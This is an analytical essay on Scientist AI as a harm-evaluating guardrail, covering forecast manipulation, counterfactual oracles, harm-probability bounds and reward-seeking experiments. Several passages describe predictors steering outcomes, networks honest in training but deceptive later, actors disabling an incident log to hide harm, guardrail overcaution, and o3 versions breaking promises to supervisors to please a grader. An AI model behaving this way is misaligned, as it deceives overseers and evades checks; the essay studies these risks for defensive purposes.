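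The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. A forecast then can't affect the outcome of a given action, but it can still change which action the hospital takes, and the hospital can test only the forecast for that action. The predictor scores best by giving an honest 90% without extra care and a false figure above 90% with it, so that the hospital withholds the care and never discovers the lie. A company that scored its evaluator only on the patches that ran would create a similar incentive to exaggerate the risk of unpredictable patches.

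Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable action then helps all of them equally, so no predictor's score rises. The main theorem assumes every predictor has access to the true probabilities. In a toy environment, training on this objective also removed manipulation the models had already learned.

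Developers need not intend to create this incentive. According to Hudson, it can also arise if a model searches for the report with the best expected score, if behavior learned from historical data carries over to a setting where forecasts have influence, or if something other than the training algorithm selects among models. Market competition can select models this way. If hospitals buy whichever predictor had the best record last year, they select for effects on patients, even if every predictor learned only from old data.

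### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

One way to remove the incentive is to reward a predictor only when nobody sees its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call such a system a counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with no reward before people read the answer. The reward is

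I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, since the oracle gets a reward only when it has no readers. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i. If the forecast became public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6, for example, earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but profits after public forecasts were still 30% higher than predicted.

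For warnings, this kind of error can be what people want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* says that a forecast of future risks should ideally be self-negating, meaning that people hear it and prevent the harm. The larger difficulty is that a harm evaluator needs real outcomes. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of a medical treatment, the answer is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Our company would likewise have to run some patches without looking at the verdict. It could do so on a copy of the database, but nobody should do it with an action that might cause a catastrophe. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by placing them only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, but the oracle's answers can then be only as good as that model.

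Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which must choose from a short list of safe answers such as yes and no. This limits what the oracle can say, and a guardrail's verdict is about as short as a message can be. But they warn that the worst questions for this design are those where giving an answer makes it come true. Even a one-bit verdict can cause great damage if it decides whether a dangerous action goes ahead.

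### Facts, claims and a fixed dataset

Bengio and colleagues try to keep the effects of deployed predictions out of training. They first turn ordinary text in the training data into a record of who said what. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have been run, and proved statements count as facts. For example, the predictor learns from a Flat Earth Society web page only that the page claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s².

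A system that explains text instead of continuing it can treat a lie as something a person did. The approach depends on true facts explaining text better than the alternatives do. One fact about a chemical can explain what thousands of people wrote about it, so a model that uses the fact should need a shorter description than one that treats each statement separately. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption that developers should test.

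The dataset then stays fixed during training. The training objective, J, is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. The objective, the rule that updates the network and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on the effects of deployed predictions. The predictor can still forecast those effects. It treats the release of an answer as an outside intervention, and no correction flows back through the released answer into the network. In the example with 0.5 and 0.95, training never compares 0.25 with 0.0475.

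Developers may add what happens after deployment to the dataset for a later training run. Oesterheld and colleagues show why this need not bring the incentive back. They study repeated retraining, in which each new forecast fits the outcomes that followed the previous one. Under suitable conditions this leads to an honest forecast, and it does not favour the most predictable one.

In their bank example, newspaper readers see a forecast of a bank run and decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. Retraining moves a first forecast below 60% towards 10%, and one above 60% towards 90%. The first forecast therefore determines whether a run is likely, but nothing in the process rewards a run. The incentive would return if the newspaper ran several predictors and kept the one with the best record. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection within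 a training run, but customers who compare rival evaluators could still do it.

When several forecasts are honest, the scaffold chooses between them by written criteria, such as a lower predicted probability of harm, so for the bank it could choose 10%. If no forecast is honest, the scaffold can release the one closest to the outcome it would produce. In Hudson's hospital, that rule gives the bad answer again, because 70% is 20 points from the resulting death rate of 90%, while any forecast above 70% is at least 50 points from the resulting rate of 20%. It would be better to ask for the death rate with and without extra care. A predictor that isn't scored on deployed results gains nothing by distorting the two answers, so it could give 20% and 90%.

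### The random walk

"No stake in the outcome" also needs a mathematical definition. Suppose we swap possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answers after any such swap, once we relabel the questions to match. In symbols, Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx), where Q(y | x) is the probability the predictor assigns to y given x, and σ is the swap.

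The exact posterior has this property. It is the prior probability of y, x and the data together, divided by the prior probability of x and the data. The swap changes neither the data nor any prior probability, so the ratio stays the same. A partly trained network will almost certainly lack the property, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat a network and its swapped counterpart alike. They admit that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

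Their example is a number z that moves up or down by one at each step. The probability of moving up equals whatever the predictor announces, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A predictor could hold z near 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever z is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Nobody could detect this steering by checking the accuracy of the forecasts.

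Now swap up and down, so that 5 becomes −5. This leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(up at z) = 1 − Q(up at −z).

If a consequence-invariant predictor announces 3/4 at 5, it must announce 1/4 at −5. It therefore cannot steer towards 10, which would require announcing 3/4 at both numbers because both are below 10.

The predictor can still hold z near 0, however, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception, but the same equation also allows a worse one. A predictor that announces 3/4 at every positive number and 1/4 at every negative number satisfies the equation while driving z ever further from 0. The symmetry therefore gives no protection if the harm is "z passes 100 in either direction". The protection also depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the predictor's language can express them, and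 Bengio and colleagues analyse neither. For example, a lost customer record has no obvious mirror image that is equally probable.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training starts from random weights and involves further chance, so it might produce a dangerous predictor even if nothing rewards danger. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never releasing a prediction. They then sort predictors into loss bands. All the predictors in a band have nearly the same value of J, so they are about equally far from the posterior overall. The bound uses two quantities:

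- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band under the random starting weights.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band, at any stage.

Write P₀ for probabilities at the start and Pₜ for probabilities after t training steps. Then

Pₜ(dangerous) = Σ Pₜ(dangerous | band) × Pₜ(band)

≤ Σ C_bad × P₀(dangerous | band) × Pₜ(band)

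≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ Pₜ(band)

= C_bad × R_shell.

The sums run over all bands. The second line uses the definition of C_bad, the third uses the definition of R_shell, and the last holds because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training can multiply it by a billion, the bound is 1, which is useless because every probability is at most 1.

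The proof is sound, but it assumes that C_bad exists and does not show that either quantity is small. Bengio and colleagues give a geometric argument that R_shell should be small. A predictor answers a huge number of possible questions, and a particular harm depends on relatively few of them. Among predictors with the same total error, few should make the errors that would allow the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that this argument is weaker if J barely penalises those errors.

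A network with random starting weights could hardly carry out an elaborate plan, but it could hardly predict anything either, so its harmlessness is little evidence that good predictors are safe. R_shell covers every band, including bands of excellent predictors that random weights would almost never produce. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need the stronger claim that few good predictors are dangerous, even though a good predictor must contain detailed models of people and their schemes.

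For C_bad, they argue that training has no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors. Danger might still correlate with something training rewards, such as skill at modelling plans. They suggest checking whether features available to the training algorithm, such as update size, help to identify dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. They also suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

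Two more assumptions concern the target. The prior and the data must be neutral, and the guardrail must be adequate even when it uses the exact posterior. The guardrail could fail this test because many releases that are acceptable one at a time could together cause harm. Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that does not need the assumption about C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the complete system becomes safe as long as the guardrail is adequate. This result gives little assurance about any predictor that people can train.

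### Ten thousand mistakes

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R_shell might be with one of their examples of H, severe mental-health harm to chatbot users. Suppose this requires the evaluator to approve 100 harmful messages for each of 100 users, which makes 10,000 mistakes. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is

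(10⁻²)^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

This result relies on the independence assumption. Suppose instead that one predictor in a million has a single fault, such as failing to notice when a user becomes dependent on the chatbot. If that fault leads it to approve all 10,000 messages, then at least one predictor in a million is dangerous, no matter how many messages the harm requires. Faults of this kind seem likely, because a network uses the same weights to answer every question. Bengio and colleagues call the figures illustrative and stress that their theorem does not assume independence. Without that assumption, though, they have no numerical estimate of R_shell.

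Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good, and a player needs about a hundred good moves to win, random play succeeds with probability 10^−200. Go programs still win because their developers train them to, which by the same arithmetic makes winning play around 10^200 times more common. The rarity of dangerous predictors is therefore reassuring only if C_bad is also small, and most of the remaining objections are reasons it might not be.

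### Goals that arise inside the network

Training might produce an inner optimiser, a learned process within the network that searches for ways to achieve some goal. In the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant argues that the model that best predicts the data will probably be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. The opposing view is that developers build predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extending it to new ones, not by locking an advanced agent in a box and ordering it to make accurate forecasts.

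Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the goal does not matter. To cause H, an inner optimiser would have to distort many safety estimates in a coordinated way. Such distortion would either increase J or show up in the predictor's explanations for its estimates.

The reply is convincing about mistakes that training can detect, but weaker about a network that answers honestly during training and dishonestly afterwards. In theory, J covers the whole family of questions, so the later dishonesty would count against the network, but an actual training run can sample only some of those questions, and mistakes on the rest go unpenalised. A fixed dataset doesn't reward this change in behaviour, so the goal behind it would have to arise as a side effect of something useful, such as a general ability to plan. The theorem can't establish how often this happens, so it has to be studied through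 experiments on reward-seeking.

### Agents that the predictor simulates

A predictor has to model people, including dishonest ones. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would be hard to train without human data, and that training on it again produces an AI that can play a malicious character. The distinction between facts and claims is supposed to prevent this. Suppose the actor has written a misleading description of its patch. The evaluator might give a 95% probability that the actor would call the patch safe, and only a 40% probability that it is safe. The evaluator needs a model of a deceptive agent to make the first estimate, but it does not have to repeat the deception in the second.

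This works if the predictor treats whether a claim is true and whether a person would say it as different questions. Most of its data consists of things people said, so it might learn to answer "is the patch safe?" with what a confident engineer would say. Bengio and colleagues expect the need for consistency to prevent this, because an answer should fit with measurements, with answers to translated or paraphrased versions of the question, and with answers about claims it implies or rules out. Developers can test for this failure by comparing the predictor's answers to both kinds of question, particularly on subjects where people are often wrong.

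### Malign hypotheses in the prior

Even the exact posterior could be dangerous if it gave too much weight to a bad hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses fit all the past data equally well, so their relative weights depend entirely on the prior. Under the first, a new patch destroys needed records with probability 0.9. The second is identical except that the patch is harmless. The guardrail's estimate of the probability of harm falls below 0.1 if the second hypothesis has more than about 89% of the weight.

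A prior that favours short descriptions offers some protection. If the exception for this patch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. But the exception may take fewer bits if the hypothesis involves a strategic agent that produced the data and chose when to mislead, because a short description of the agent and its goal could imply the exception without listing it.

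Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being malicious itself, because it has no objective for its own outputs. They add that if such a model came to dominate the posterior, people could find it by asking the predictor to explain the data, and that it would raise estimates of harm, since malicious agents do harmful things. This last point is right if the hypothesis describes an agent that will openly cause harm, but it does not help with a hypothesis that has been accurate so far and gives a low probability of harm in the one case that matters. Consequence-invariance does not help either, because the misleading estimate would already be part of the training target.

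### Knowledge that the predictor does not report

A network may contain information that its answers do not express. It might represent that a cleaning job empties the temporary folder every Sunday, yet give a low estimate of harm for the patch that moves records there. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The problem is hard because developers can directly correct a system's answers only where they know the truth themselves. In those cases, a system that reports the information it contains can perform just as well as one that reports what people would believe.

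Bengio's proposal is a partial solution. The predictor uses ordinary language for both the observed data and the hidden causes in its explanations, so people can ask about those causes directly. We can treat its answers as "true" when the probability is near 1, "false" when it is near 0, and "unknown" in between. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, the confident answers become trustworthy. The predictor may still answer "unknown" when it has the information. This is safer than a confident wrong answer because a cautious guardrail can block any action whose effects are unknown, though it would then raise more false alarms.

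Future harm is rarely certain, so we can ask whether the posterior probability that the patch will destroy needed records lies between, say, 0.01 and 0.02, rather than whether the patch will destroy them. The prior and the data determine the posterior, so the statement that it lies in this range is true or false even though the harm is uncertain. The predictor can then answer "true", "false" or "unknown" as before.

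The guarantee applies in the limit of enough training, and to typical questions, not all questions. Bengio and colleagues define a failure as a confident answer that the posterior does not support. With their tolerance at 0.1, this would include an estimate below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They show that such failures become rare among the questions people ask in use, assuming the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on those questions. But a finished predictor may still fail on some questions, and an actor that keeps rewriting its patch could find them. A failure on one question in a million, which would be a small problem if questions arrived at random, is serious if the actor can choose the questions.

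When an audience member asked which part of the programme would prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of these hidden variables might drift. The predictor could give consistent answers about "needed records" while using the phrase for something slightly different. He has arguments against this but cannot rule it out, and he suggests tests that compare the predictor's usage with that of an ordinary language model. Knowledge that the network cannot put into words at all remains inaccessible. To show that such knowledge is not dangerous, Bengio and colleagues rely on the claim that harmful patterns of error are rare, so this part of the argument is no stronger than their case for a small C_bad × R_shell.

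### Does causal understanding require acting?

A harm evaluator has to know what an action would cause, and data from passive observation can mislead it. Suppose databases with frequent clean-ups lose more records. The clean-ups may cause the losses, or companies may clean up more often because they have already lost records, or careless management may cause both. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a system cannot find the correct causal model without either taking actions or making causal assumptions. It also argues that a system that cannot explore will always lag behind one that can.

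A commenter replies that useful causal assumptions are easy to find. For example, causes generally come before their effects, and people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. The essay's author responds that a system that relies on this only indexes human knowledge and is not a scientist.

For an evaluator of database patches, an index of human knowledge might be enough. The objection also conflates learning from experiments with performing them. A predictor may need experimental data to learn about causes, but someone else can run the experiments. If engineers have tried different clean-up schedules on otherwise similar databases, the predictor can learn the schedules' effects from their records. Bengio and colleagues add that the scaffold or a human researcher can run new experiments, and developers can add the results to a later dataset.

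The objection is stronger when the actor proposes something unprecedented. The evaluator would then need new experiments, and somebody would have to decide which ones are informative and safe. If people decide, the evaluator may be too slow to keep up with the actor. If developers train the predictor to decide and reward it for the results, they reintroduce the feedback that the design excludes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover this kind of training. They would allow a learned component to select tools, provided that its success is measured by how much it improves the approximation to the posterior.

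### What the argument excludes

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and covers only the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. The argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues measure safety relative to the posterior, so if nothing in the data indicates that a quarterly job reads the old table, a perfect predictor could approve the deletion and still count as safe. LawZero also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is plausible if safety means the absence of hidden goals, but the company can lose its records even if the predictor has none.

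The argument also does not cover misuse. Someone could ask an honest predictor which records the company would miss least, then use the answer to delete evidence of a fraud. The guardrail might block such a question, but the theorem does not show that it would.

Third, the theorem does not cover agents built on top of the predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* imagines a user who asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an AI agent. That agent could be dangerous even if the answer is accurate and the predictor has no goals. The theorem also does not cover a system in which the predictor guards a separate actor, because it concerns only the predictor's own released answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of this combined system, and of several interacting predictors, to future work.

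They also set aside questions designed to fool the predictor. They expect that treating text as a record of who said what will help, because an instruction hidden in a patch would be only a record of something the actor wrote. But an actor can also search for patches whose harm the evaluator underestimates, without hiding any instructions in them. A guardrail faces this search pressure in ordinary use, and even a predictor with no reason to deceive could fail under it.

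## Theory: how far an estimate of harm can be guaranteed

An honest evaluator can still be wrong if its evidence supports the wrong account of the world, for example when the data contains no sign of the quarterly job. A guarantee about the real probability of harm has to allow for this kind of error.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a guarantee of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* In their framework, a theory assigns a probability to everything the evaluator might observe and a probability of harm to every proposed action. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories fit the evidence equally well, where one unknown member is right. If the evaluator averages their estimates, the other members might outweigh the right one. The highest estimate cannot be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's. Real theories are not equally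 plausible, so the designers have to decide when a theory is too implausible to count.

### The most alarming plausible theory

Suppose the evaluator is considering three theories about the deletion patch. The figures are invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No program reads the table | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| A quarterly job reads it | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| A yearly audit reads it | 0.02 | 0.90 |

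The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 0.075. The paper proposes two rules that are more cautious. One multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and reports that theory's probability of harm. The products here are 0.009, 0.048 and 0.018, so this rule picks the quarterly-job theory and reports 0.60.

The other rule ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then reports the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept. (This α is unrelated to the log-odds limit in the 2026 guardrail.) With α = 0.1, the rule keeps only the top theory and reports 0.01. With α = 0.05, it also keeps the quarterly-job theory and reports 0.60. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and reports 0.90. A guardrail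 that blocks anything above 0.10 would therefore allow the patch at α = 0.1 but block it at the two smaller values.

### Independent data

The product rule has a guarantee when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, such as a random sample of past patches. Write T* for the true theory, T for the theory with the largest product, x for the action and its context, and D for the data. After some number of observations, N, it is always the case that

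P(H | x, T*, D) ≤ P(H | x, T, D).

With enough data, the true theory, T*, has the highest posterior. From then on, T has a posterior no higher than that of T*, but the product of its posterior and its probability of harm is at least as large. T's probability of harm must therefore be at least as large as that of T*.

The theorem does not give a value for N, and before N the rule can be less cautious than an average weighted by the posteriors. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and puts the probability of harm at 0.5, while a rival has a posterior of 0.9 and puts it at 0.06. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its probability of harm gives 0.05 for the true theory and 0.054 for the rival, so the rule reports the rival's estimate of 6%. The weighted average is 10.4%.

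How long this lasts depends on how much the theories' predictions differ, which relative entropy measures. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by that amount. If 10% of patches lose records and the rival predicts 5%, it takes about 330 patches on average to move from even odds to a thousand to one. If the true rate is 0.1% and the rival predicts 0.01%, it takes about 4,900. Evidence about rare harms therefore builds up slowly, unless the theories also disagree about more common events.

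### Dependent data

An actor's observations are not independent, because each patch changes the database that the next patch will work on, so the true theory may never become the most probable one. Suppose the true theory assigns the first observation a probability of 5%, a rival assigns it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the odds of the true theory against the rival fall by a factor of twenty, and no later evidence can restore them.

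Bengio and colleagues show that such bad luck is limited, with at most a δ probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior. They explain the proof by treating 1 divided by the posterior as the price of a share. This price does not rise on average, so nobody can expect to profit by buying the share. But if the price had more than a δ chance of reaching 1/δ times its starting value, a buyer could expect a profit by selling at that point.

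It follows that the ranking rule will probably keep the true theory. If it does, the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps is at least the true one. The chance that the rule never underestimates harm is at least

1 − α / P(T*),

where P(T*) is the prior weight of the true theory. With a prior weight of 0.1 and α = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.9. With α = 0.2, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing.

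The paper also gives a bound on the probability of harm for the product rule, which is the largest product divided by δ × P(T*). In the database example, with δ and P(T*) both at 0.1, the bound is 0.048 / 0.01 = 4.8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The guarantee for the ranking rule covers all times and all proposed actions at once. An actor could rewrite its patch a thousand times without finding a variant whose harm the rule underestimates, except in the unlucky cases the formula already allows for. This protects against such a search much better than a guarantee about typical questions would. But it assumes that the evaluator calculates the posterior exactly.

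### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. There are ten actions, each with a known subset of ten features. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An action's mean reward is the number of these features it has, and actual rewards vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely and updates these probabilities after every reward. It tends to choose actions with a high expected reward, but not always the one with the highest.

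If a reward exceeds the best action's mean reward, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The best action therefore kills the agent half the time. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten actions.

The experiment compared four guardrails, each of which rejected an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold C. Three used the average, the product rule and the ranking rule, respectively. The fourth used the true hidden list, which was not available to the others. The product rule had no guarantee in this test because the agent's choices meant the data were not independent.

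Bengio and colleagues measured deaths and mean reward over 10,000 episodes for different values of C. The cheating guardrail had no deaths when C was small enough, but at C = 0.1 its death rate was moderately high, even though it knew the true probabilities. This is because the guardrail then permits actions whose mean is two points below the best, and each of these has a 2.3% chance of exploding. An agent that took such actions for all 25 steps would die in about 44% of episodes. At C = 0.01, the riskiest permitted action is three points below the best, and the same calculation gives about 3%.

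The experiment also measured how often the ranking rule overestimated harm. Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so α = 0.0001 guarantees a rate of about 90%, and any α above roughly 0.001 guarantees nothing. With a large α, the rule usually underestimated the harm of dangerous actions, as expected, because a large α leaves very few theories. At α = 1, the rule uses only the most probable one. Lowering α can only add theories, so given the same history the guardrail forbids at least as many actions. The agent then loses reward and may have no permitted action left.

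The experiment supports the mathematics under ideal conditions, where the true theory is certain to be on the list and a computer can calculate the posterior over 1,024 candidates exactly. A real evaluator would need a neural network to approximate the posterior. One open problem listed in the paper is how to stop an actor from learning to exploit that network's errors. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a co-author agrees that building the Bayesian oracle is the hard part and describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety.

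In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects safety to improve with computing power, as the approximation of the posterior gets better. But the posterior covers only the theories under consideration, so extra computing power doesn't help if all of them are wrong.

### If the true theory is missing

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates and to have some prior weight, a condition called realizability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the guarantee has "no graceful degradation" if this condition fails, and that checking the condition is as hard as the original problem. To know that the candidates include a correct account of everything relevant to harm, people would have to know that the evaluator's picture of the world is adequate, which is what the guarantee was meant to establish.

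In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues reply by letting theories use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. They appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and conclude that this language can express every known scientific model. Because every description in it is finite, the candidate theories can also be numbered one by one, as the 2024 proofs require.

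A broader language makes it more plausible that the true theory is on the list, but it weakens the guarantee for any given α because it gives that theory little weight. The prior intended in the 2026 paper favours short descriptions, so each extra bit roughly halves a theory's weight. A true theory 100 bits long would start with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and a 90% guarantee would need an α of about 10⁻³¹. A full account of a company, its software and its customers would surely be much longer than 100 bits. Nobody knows the true theory's weight anyway, so nobody can calculate how small α must be.

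According to the 2024 paper, if the candidate theories are only roughly right and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. If two are equally close, it may never settle on one. For example, if a coin is fair and the only candidates are a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of heads, the posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one and in the other.

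The theory closest to the truth overall can still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose deletions at the end of the financial year lose needed records 20% of the time, and they make up one observation in a thousand. Theory A puts this risk at 1% but predicts everything else perfectly. Theory B has the risk right but predicts query times slightly badly, which adds 0.001 units of relative entropy from the truth per observation. A's mistake adds only about 0.0004 per observation on average. After 100,000 observations, the typical odds favour A by more than a trillion trillion to one, so any ordinary α excludes B, whose risk estimate would have blocked the deletion.

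A weaker guarantee can still hold when the fit is imperfect. Suppose no history of observations is more than K times as probable in reality as it is under one of the candidates. The same proof then shows that the ranking rule always keeps that candidate with probability at least 1 − Kα / P(candidate). With K = 2, a prior weight of 0.1 and α = 0.01, the guarantee falls from 90% to 80%. But K can grow with time. If each observation can be 1% more probable than the candidate implies, K can reach 10 after about 230 observations, and the guaranteed probability falls to zero. Keeping the candidate also helps only if its estimate of harm is nearly right for the action in question.

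So the criticism is right about an evaluator for a general agent, which would face new situations for years, but it is less damaging for a narrow tool. Engineers can list the programs with access to a database and check whether any candidate theory predicts last year's patches well. If none does, they know something is missing and can send decisions to a person. But that check won't reveal a missing theory that matters only for an action nobody has tried.

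### The price of caution

Some alarming theories, such as "every deletion so far has been harmless, but the next one will destroy the company", fit any amount of past evidence. If this theory takes ten more bits to describe than the true theory, it has about a thousandth of the true theory's weight, and past deletions cannot reduce that further. The ranking rule discards it at α = 0.01, but at α = 0.0001 the rule may keep it and block the deletion. The deletion then never runs, so no new evidence arrives to refute the theory.

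Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, so that the evidence can come from the mentor's actions instead of the agent's. An engineer could run a few deletions under supervision. This would help with routine work, but the mentor would have to know which actions were harmless, and an agent is most valuable on tasks where no engineer knows this.

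Unlike an average, the worst-case rule can also guard against tampering with the evidence of harm. Suppose the company learns about lost records from an incident log. One theory defines harm as losing a needed record, and another defines it as a log entry reporting such a loss. While the log works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. They disagree about a patch that switches the log off and then deletes records. If the worst-case rule has kept both theories, it uses the higher estimate of harm and blocks the patch. This protection covers only the first such attempt. If one succeeds, the log will show no losses, and the evidence will start to favour the wrong definition.

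### Small risks across many actions

The cheating guardrail let agents die even though it had the right probability for every action. If each of n actions has an independent probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 2024 paper gives the example of an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of killing it, and so dies about 93% of the time. An agent that submits a hundred patches a day, each with a 0.1% risk of harm, has about a 50% chance of causing harm within a week.

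The 2026 paper suggests a fixed risk budget, which would allow very little risk for each action. To keep the total risk to no more than 1% over 10,000 patches, the guardrail could allow each patch a risk of one in a million. This works even if the risks are not independent, because the chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But few evaluators could justify an estimate that small, and under the worst-case rule a single surviving theory with a higher estimate would block the patch.

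Adding up the risks can also overstate the danger. Suppose every deletion of old records is harmful if a yearly audit needs them and harmless if not, and the evaluator puts the chance that the audit needs them at 1%. A hundred deletions then carry a total risk of 1%, but the formula for independent risks would give 63%. The evaluator would do better to estimate the harm of the whole series under each theory and then combine the estimates. To do that, it must forecast the actor's later proposals, which may change in response to earlier verdicts.

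Some actions are harmful only in combination. Suppose one patch deletes a table's backup and another deletes the original. Either deletion is harmless as long as the other copy exists, but together they destroy the data. An evaluator that checks both patches against a copy of the system made before either ran could approve both. If it checks them in order and is told that the first has run, it can catch the second.

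The 2026 paper leaves open whether the risk budget should reset after each episode. If it does, an actor can spread a harmful plan over several episodes. If it never resets, even a careful actor will eventually use it up and have to stop work.

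## Experiments on hidden motives, inspection and retraining

LawZero's July 2026 paper specifies a predictor but not a finished method for training it, so experimenters have had to study other systems, nearly all of them language models. Developers first train these models to imitate human writing and then adjust them by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces recent misbehaviour by AI agents to both stages. Imitation passes on the goals of the people who wrote the text, and reinforcement then favours whatever human raters approve of, which can include flattery and schemes the raters fail to notice.

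The planned predictor would differ at both stages. Bengio and colleagues specify that it should not start from a pre-trained language model, and consequence-invariant training would never reward it for its effects on the world. They suggest fine-tuning a language model with their objective and rewritten data to see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately. Without that comparison, a bad result for an ordinary language model is mainly a warning to companies that use one as an evaluator today, though it is also weak evidence about which parts of training to avoid.

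### Whom does the model try to satisfy?

A model that tries to satisfy its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

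They trained each model on about 9,200 invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version of this material, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model got similar material with the preferences swapped. Either style gives working code, so if the first copy writes more compact lists than the second, the model is siding with the grader. With R as the share of programs that use compact lists, the measure is

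logit R(grader prefers them) − logit R(leadership prefers them).

The method needs two parties whose preferences conflict. In early trials the researchers changed only one party's preference, and models guessed that the others shared it. For example, one model trained to please leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured compact lists, reasoned that leadership would endorse the law, and switched to compact lists.

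Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later versions sided more with the grader. The gap changed much less when the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to all documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems but uncertain in some comparisons on realistic programming exercises.

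In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to either break the promise or fail the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leadership that wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
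|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

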